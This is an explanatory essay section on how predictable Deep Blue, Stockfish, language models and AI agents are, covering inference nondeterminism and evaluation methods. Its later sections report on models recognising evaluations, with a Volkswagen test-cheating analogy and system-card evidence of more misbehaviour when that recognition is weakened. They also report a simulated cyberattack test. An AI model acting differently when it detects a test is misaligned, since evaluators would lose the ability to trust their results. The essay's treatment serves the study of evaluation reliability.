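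However, the simulation might not give a single answer. Deutsch accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If quantum events can tip a close decision, the simulation would contain some branches in which Kasparov takes the rook and others in which he moves the queen. The predictor would learn how much weight each move has, but not which move the spectators in its own branch will see. This uncertainty would come from quantum physics and would affect dull decisions as much as creative ones.

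### Options and free choice

Kasparov might also object that he was free to choose. *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* argues that a program has a choice because the rules allow it several moves. McAllester's argument starts from the same feeling of freedom. When he hasn't yet decided between two actions, both seem open to him, and he sees no difference between that and a program that hasn't finished calculating. For him, free will means only having options.

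One reader objected that a thrown rock would have free will by this definition, since it too could go in various directions and goes in one. But a rock doesn't compare the places it might land. Deep Blue examined both Qb6 and axb5, scored them, and would have chosen differently if the scores had been different enough. This comparison makes a move an option for the machine, and McAllester's appeal to legal moves leaves it out.

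It also gives a more realistic count of a person's options. Another reader, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), recalled telling McAllester in the 1980s that he usually considered two or three moves in a position. McAllester couldn't believe the number was so low. By this measure, a strong human player in Deep Blue's place at move 36 might have had three options instead of 33.

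The reader who brought up the rock preferred a definition of free will that excludes anything determined. By that definition, the idealised Deep Blue would not have free will, but a program that picks at random between equally good moves would not be ruled out. The International Master believed that chess programs chose their opening moves randomly and then played deterministically. Such a program would then have free will only in the opening, for the first ten moves or so.

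Defining free will as unpredictability doesn't work much better because, as another reader pointed out, whether someone is unpredictable depends on what the predictor knows. Aaronson tries to avoid this by asking what the best predictor allowed by physics could do. He regards unpredictability to that predictor as necessary but not sufficient for free will. He admits that many people would still call their actions free if a computer in another room had predicted them all days in advance.

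Dennett thinks that freedom and determinism are compatible, and in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he uses chess programs and the Game of Life to explain why. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbours are live. The starting pattern therefore determines the grid's whole future, yet Dennett argues that a complex enough pattern could detect a threat and avoid it. In his view, an event can be determined without being inevitable, if "inevitable" means that nothing anyone does can avoid it.

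He treats "could have done otherwise" in a similar way. Suppose two chess programs play a long series of games on a deterministic computer, and one loses a game in which it didn't castle. To find out whether it could have castled, a programmer would change something small, such as the time available or the next number from its random-number generator, because restarting it from exactly the same state would produce the same move every time. The program could have castled if it does so in many of these nearby cases, but not if its author forgot to include castling.

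In this sense, Deep Blue could have played Qb6 in game 2, because a slightly shorter search might have led it to choose that move. A predictor with the machine's exact state and timing could still have been certain that it would play axb5. Likewise, Kasparov could have drawn that game instead of resigning. He had more than enough skill to find the drawing line, and he might have found it with a few more minutes or less respect for the machine. In that sense he could have drawn even if his state at the time made his resignation certain.

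Kasparov had far more options than Deep Blue, whose program chose between chess moves. He could also offer a draw, accuse IBM of cheating or walk out. He could defy a prediction he had been told about, but so could Scriven's programmed contrarian. Both are differences of degree, since a programmer can add options to a machine. They make Kasparov harder to predict because the predictor has to know more and calculate more, and unlimited computation would handle the calculation.

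## Predicting today's chess engines and language models

SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* describes a 2026 speed test that computer makers use to compare processors. The chess engine Stockfish searches eleven positions from well-known games. One is the position before move 36 of game 2, where Deep Blue preferred axb5 to Qb6. A computer passes only if its output matches a file of expected results, so Stockfish must carry out exactly the same search on every run.

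### When Stockfish repeats its move

To make the search repeatable, SPEC runs Stockfish on one thread (a single sequence of instructions) and stops it at a set depth instead of a set time. It also fixes the amount of memory for stored results, because Stockfish can search further when it finds more stored results.

Limiting a search to a fixed number of positions makes it as repeatable as limiting it to a fixed depth. Hyatt writes in *Deterministic chess algorithm* that a program that searches the same position for the same number of steps, with everything else equal, will play the same move with the same score. Stockfish's developers rely on this. *Creating my first test* tells Stockfish contributors to run a standard set of searches and use the total number of positions searched, such as 4,190,940, as the signature of their version, which works only if the total is the same on every run.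 Lichess also chose one thread and a target number of positions for its game analysis, so that the quality would be the same on any computer.

People who want the strongest move usually run the engine on many threads, and the Stockfish project's FAQ recommends using nearly all the threads a computer has. These threads share stored results and work in a varying order, so runs can differ for the same reason as Deep Blue's. SPEC says that the parallel methods of all the top programs have this problem and can't reasonably be made deterministic. Simon (2018), in *stockfish different evaluation values*, explains a case in which a user ran Stockfish twice on the same position with two threads. It chose d1 to f3 the first time and c1 to d2 the second, with scores only two hundredths of a pawn apart.

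A clock can also change the move with only one thread, because Stockfish searches fewer positions if the computer is busy with something else. Someone with a copy of the engine can therefore be certain of its move under SPEC's settings. Under a clock, or on several threads, they may have to run the copy many times and give a percentage for each move, as with Deep Blue.

### How a language model produces text

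A language model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in all the text so far and calculates a score for every possible next token. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

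A token with score *z* has a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 88 and 12 per cent at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher-scoring token's probability approaches 100 per cent, so programs treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take the most likely token.

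At higher temperatures, the draws normally come from a random-number generator, which is a deterministic program. A predictor who has the model's parameters (weights), the full input and the generator's starting number, or seed, can repeat the draws. Without the seed, exact prediction soon becomes very unlikely to succeed as the text gets longer. If the most likely token has a 99 per cent chance at every step, the chance that a 1,000-token text follows the most likely choice throughout is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

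Language models often give different text for the same input even at a temperature of zero, where they don't choose tokens at random and so should give the same text every time.

### Why the likeliest token can change

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so they round after an addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4.

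- **(1,230 + 4) + 4:** The first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,234 again, so the answer is 1,230.
- **1,230 + (4 + 4):** The first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it first subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

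A language model's scores come from an enormous number of additions, and the order of those additions can depend on what else the server is doing, because servers handle several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a chip with two processing units. If the request is alone, the chip splits the sum between the units and gets (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four requests, both units are already busy, so a single unit adds all four numbers in order, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The two answers may differ in the last digit.

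Thinking Machines Lab tested the common explanation that the variation comes from processing units finishing at unpredictable times, which was a real problem for Deep Blue. It did the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also give the same answers. But each user controls only one of those requests, so anyone trying to predict a model's answer has to include everyone else's requests in the state.

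Stockfish largely avoids the rounding problem, although it also uses a neural network. The network does most of its arithmetic in fixed-point numbers, which computers add like whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't change the result.

### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

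All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Predicting the most likely token at that point would have been correct 99.2 per cent of the time, but predicting the most common complete text would have been correct only 7.8 per cent of the time.

Rounding can change which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost the same score, which is rare. But each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, saw this pattern when they ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged almost immediately and permanently.

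*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics processors can alter the answers too. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a small early difference can change all the working that follows.

### What it costs to make a model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the parts of the program that add numbers so that they always add them in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical.

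A fixed order is slower because it stops the chip from dividing up the work in the fastest way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, that uses the same remedy. Gond and colleagues found that this mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens a second on large jobs. It did much worse in a test with 11 simultaneous requests, because all 11 had to use the slower method even though only one needed a repeatable answer.

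| Test | Ordinary method | Fixed order of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers | 26 seconds | 42–55 seconds |
| Gond and colleagues: 11 requests at once | 931 tokens a second | 415 tokens a second |
| Zhao and colleagues: one step for 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |

Both 2026 teams found faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens quickly in the ordinary way, then check them in fixed-size groups and redo everything after the first mismatch. This produced 911 tokens a second in the test with 11 requests. Zhao and colleagues fill the empty places in each batch with dummy requests to keep the batch size constant while the model generates text. This cut the step in the table from 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6.

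Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the repeatable modes always work. They changed how the server did the calculation and checked whether the scores for the next token stayed identical to the last bit. On a Llama model, three of the four repeatable configurations passed every test. The fourth, an SGLang configuration, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons when scores calculated while the model was writing a text were compared with scores calculated by feeding the same text back in. On a Gemma model, all four configurations failed some comparisons in every kind of test.

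Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that its scores depend only on the request, under stated assumptions about the hardware and software. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes. The standard is also stricter than most predictors need, since a difference in the last bit rarely changes the chosen token, but those rare changes matter to a predictor who wants to be certain about a text of thousands of tokens.

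So rounding is an engineering problem with a known solution that has moderate drawbacks. Everything that determines the result is inside a machine its owner can control, whereas we lack the facts about Kasparov's brain needed to predict his moves.

### Models that act through tools

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that can search the web, run programs or send messages. The model writes a request to use a tool, another program carries it out, and the reply becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate its next token. Each reply is an input that wasn't there when the task began.

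Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest train to York, and a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent five minutes earlier. The copy finds a seat for £30 and books it, so the real agent can't find that seat and chooses a later train. The prediction is wrong because the two calculations had different inputs, even though both were repeatable.

The tool can also cause variation. If the agent calls Stockfish for a chess move and Stockfish runs on eight threads, the original and the copy may receive different moves.

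A copy of the agent given a recording of the replies the agent received would repeat its actions. But like a record of Deep Blue's timing, the recording would exist only after the agent had acted. To predict the actions, the predictor has to know beforehand what replies the agent will get from the outside world, which may mean simulating a website, its other customers and the railway.

A predictor could prepare for every possible reply, as it could for each of Kasparov's legal moves, but the computation required grows quickly. If an agent uses tools 20 times and each reply can take ten forms that matter, there are 10^20 sequences of replies. With unlimited computation, a predictor could find what the agent would do in each case, but not which replies will arrive.

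The outside world affects prediction less when the task is narrow. An agent that adds up a column of figures with a calculator always gets the same results, so a copy of the agent will predict it well.

### Why testers report rates

Testers of AI agents usually run the same task several times and report how often the agent succeeds. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's model carried out a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

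If the true success rate is 30 per cent, the best prediction for a single attempt is failure, which is right 70 per cent of the time. But someone who tries ten times has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97. The success rate is therefore more useful for judging risk than a prediction of any one attempt.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in training), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished a different simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement.

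Replacing a model's checkpoint but keeping its name creates the same problem as the changes Deep Blue's team made between games. A user may think they are predicting the model they tested last month when they are predicting its successor.

The rates also depend on the test conditions. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt and expected a higher limit to improve the results. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

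### When the model can recognise a test

Running a copy of a model in a simulated situation predicts its real behaviour only if the differences between the simulation and the real situation don't affect what the model does. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars, for example, detected the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. The cars passed every time, but these repeatable results were a poor guide to their emissions on the road.

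A language model may find similar clues in its input, such as an invented company name or a temptation that is too convenient. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92 per cent.

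Recognising a test makes the forecast less reliable only if the model would otherwise behave differently. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some evidence that this recognition can change behaviour. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

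Both sets of figures are for 2025 models, and newer models may well be better at noticing tests. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written output is an incomplete measure. More computation doesn't help, because repeating a test only gives a more precise measure of how the model behaves in that test, which may differ from how it behaves in real use. Testers can instead reuse inputs from real conversations, which removes many of the clues that it is a test. This is harder for agents, because their tools would have to give realistic replies throughout a long task.

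### Forecasting without running every case

A company may test a model on a few thousand questions before millions of people use it, so a behavior that never appears in the test may then occur every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test.

They estimated the probability that each question would produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. That probability can be far too small to show up in ordinary testing, but a researcher with access to the token probabilities can calculate how likely a particular output is without waiting for it to appear. They then looked at how the largest of these probabilities grew as they added questions.

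Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million questions will have a chance of about 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues found that the real trend, which has a more complicated formula, was regular enough to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

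The method doesn't identify which question will cause the trouble. It also assumes that users will ask the same sort of questions as the testers. If people find a new kind of request that works much better, the old trend won't include it.

Other research predicts success on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions on 18 scales for such things as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge an answer needs. They worked out from a model's past results what level it could handle on each scale, and used this to predict whether it would answer a new question correctly. The predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time for models such as GPT-4o.

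Like the move-match rates in chess, that figure should be compared with a baseline. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80 per cent of the time. A predictor that is right 88 per cent of the time would remove only two fifths of that person's errors. Predicting whether an answer will be right is also much less than predicting its exact words. But the predictor doesn't have to run the model on the new question.

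### The developer, the user and the model itself

How far someone can predict a language model depends mainly on what they have access to.

| Predictor | What it has | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of the weights | The network, the seed and control of the server | The exact text, if it also has every input; otherwise, the probability of any particular text for a given input |
| An outside user | The answers to their own requests | Rates, from repeated trials |
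| The model itself | The text in front of it and whatever training has built into its weights | Some features of its own answers |

Anyone who has a language model's weights can calculate, for any input, the model's probability for every possible next token, which nobody can do for Kasparov's next move. They can also multiply the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens to find the probability of the whole answer. Estimating the chance that an answer will have a general feature, such as rudeness, takes more work because so many texts would count. With unlimited computation, they could add up the probabilities of all those texts.

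An outside user usually can't see the instructions a company places before the conversation, or the other requests on the server. They can ask the same question many times, but that is a weak way to rule out rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in none of 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent, because the chance of missing it every time would be 0.97^100, or roughly 5 per cent.

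A language model's weights do its calculations but don't appear in the text it takes in, so containing them doesn't necessarily make the model the best predictor of its own replies. Asking a model how it would reply to a question also gives it a different input from the question itself, and its answer comes from a different calculation. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) trained models to predict features of their own replies. These models did better than other models trained on records of the same replies, which suggests that they had some information about themselves that the records lacked. This worked only on simple tasks.

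Unlike with Deep Blue, anyone who can write to a language model can also tell it a forecast. If the model follows an instruction to avoid whichever move the user predicts, it becomes a contrarian player like the three-line program, even at temperature zero on a perfectly repeatable server.
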